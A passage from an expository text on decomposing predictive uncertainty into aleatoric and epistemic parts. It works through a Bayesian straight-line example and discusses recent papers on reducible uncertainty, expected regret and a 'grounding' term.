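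The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower this uncertainty, on average. To calculate it, one has to say where the data will come from. The table shows several options for predicting a reading at x = 10, starting from a variance of 0.446:

| further readings | expected fall | variance left |
|---|---|---|
| one at x = 0 | 0.001 | 0.445 |
| one at each of the five inputs | 0.203 | 0.244 |
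| one at x = 10 | 0.370 | 0.076 |
| unlimited, at x = 0 | 0.008 | 0.438 |
| unlimited, at the five inputs | 0.406 | 0.040 |

The division into 0.04 and 0.406 appears only in the last row. With unlimited readings at x = 0, the irreducible part would be 0.438, which includes the uncertainty about the slope that remained after the prior experiments. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that with unlimited data, its source stops mattering if the model has the right form, the updating is exactly Bayesian and the inputs cover the whole input space densely. Because these conditions are strict and data are never unlimited, they recommend estimating the effect of a realistic number of new observations.

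On this view, the usual epistemic term, the mutual information, is only an estimate of how far uncertainty will fall in the long run. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it in models simple enough to calculate everything exactly, and found that it could be far off when data were few. It was closer to the information that one further observation would provide about the parameters. They suggest that this is why it still works well for choosing the next observation.

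The parameter term can also be understood without reference to future data, as the expected regret of the current prediction. Regret is the extra error a predictor makes compared with the best possible one. Under squared loss, the regret at x is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, and for the straight line its expected value under the posterior equals the parameter term. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that common epistemic scores estimate regret, and they therefore test these scores by how well they identify cases with high regret.

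### The case for keeping the two words

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier replied to the critics in 2026 with a paper whose title calls the dichotomy "meaningful and indispensable" for machine learning. According to the summary by Alamri, Caprio and Brown in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), they argue that whether uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what the analyst may change, such as the amount of data, the input variables or the type of model. Once the analyst has stated this, the division is clear, even if the same uncertainty would be classified differently in another setup. Sale and colleagues regard the alleged failures as "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks", not of the distinction.

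Defending the division this way means conceding most of what Der Kiureghian, Ditlevsen and Young argue. The remaining disagreement with Bickford Smith and colleagues is mainly about whether two terms are enough. Two may be enough for a well-specified problem in which only the amount of data can change. An analyst who can also change the model and the input variables needs to know whether more data, a different model or different inputs would help, and she can't tell that from the word "epistemic" alone.

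Alamri and colleagues accept the two words on the condition that the analyst states which resource is supposed to reduce the uncertainty: data, a more flexible model or more computation. They also add a term that the usual split lacks. Imagine drawing an outcome from the model's own predictive distribution and measuring its squared distance from the true mean μ. On average, this distance is

(average predicted mean − μ)² + variance of the predicted means + average noise variance

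The last two terms are the familiar variances. Alamri and colleagues call the first term grounding because it compares the model with reality. If the true curve is the quadratic fitted earlier, whose height at x = 10 is 8.4, the three terms for the Bayesian straight line are 8.0, 0.41 and 0.04, so the two familiar variances make up only 5 percent of the total. Calculating the grounding term requires the true mean, so outside simulations one can at best estimate it.

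Alamri and colleagues showed the effect of each resource on a simulated classification problem with a curved boundary between the classes. Logistic regression, which can only fit a straight boundary, gave predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, however much data it was trained on. Very small neural networks had the same problem, but widening the network removed it when there were 20,000 training cases. An analyst who saw only that more data didn't help might have mistaken the excess uncertainty for noise.

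More data can also raise the reported uncertainty. Networks in the same study were overconfident with few training cases and became less confident as the data grew, while their predictions moved closer to the truth. The maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance also rises, on average, with more data, because its downward bias shrinks.

### Where the definitions agree

The table gives four quantities that researchers have called aleatoric, calculated for the straight line at x = 10 with a true noise variance of 0.04. "Unlimited data" means unlimited readings at the inputs already used.

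| situation | average noise variance under the posterior | model's variance after unlimited data | squared error of the best line | true variance of y given x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| line is right, noise known | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| line is right, noise unknown | 0.144 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| line is right, all readings at x = 0 | 0.04 | 100.04 | undetermined | 0.04 |
| true curve is the quadratic | 0.04 | 0.04 | 7.88 | 0.04 |

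The first row is the basic linear model with Gaussian noise and inputs that take at least two values. Here the definitions agree, and the parameter term is all of the epistemic uncertainty. Young's objection doesn't affect this case, because repeating the readings determines both coefficients. The correlations from image classification don't affect it either, because the noise term is the same at every x while the parameter term changes with x.

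The objection about unmeasured variables applies to the first row, but it doesn't show that the definitions conflict. If a heater reading explained part of the noise, all four entries would decrease together.

In the last row, three of the four columns show 0.04 even though the best line misses the true curve by 2.8.
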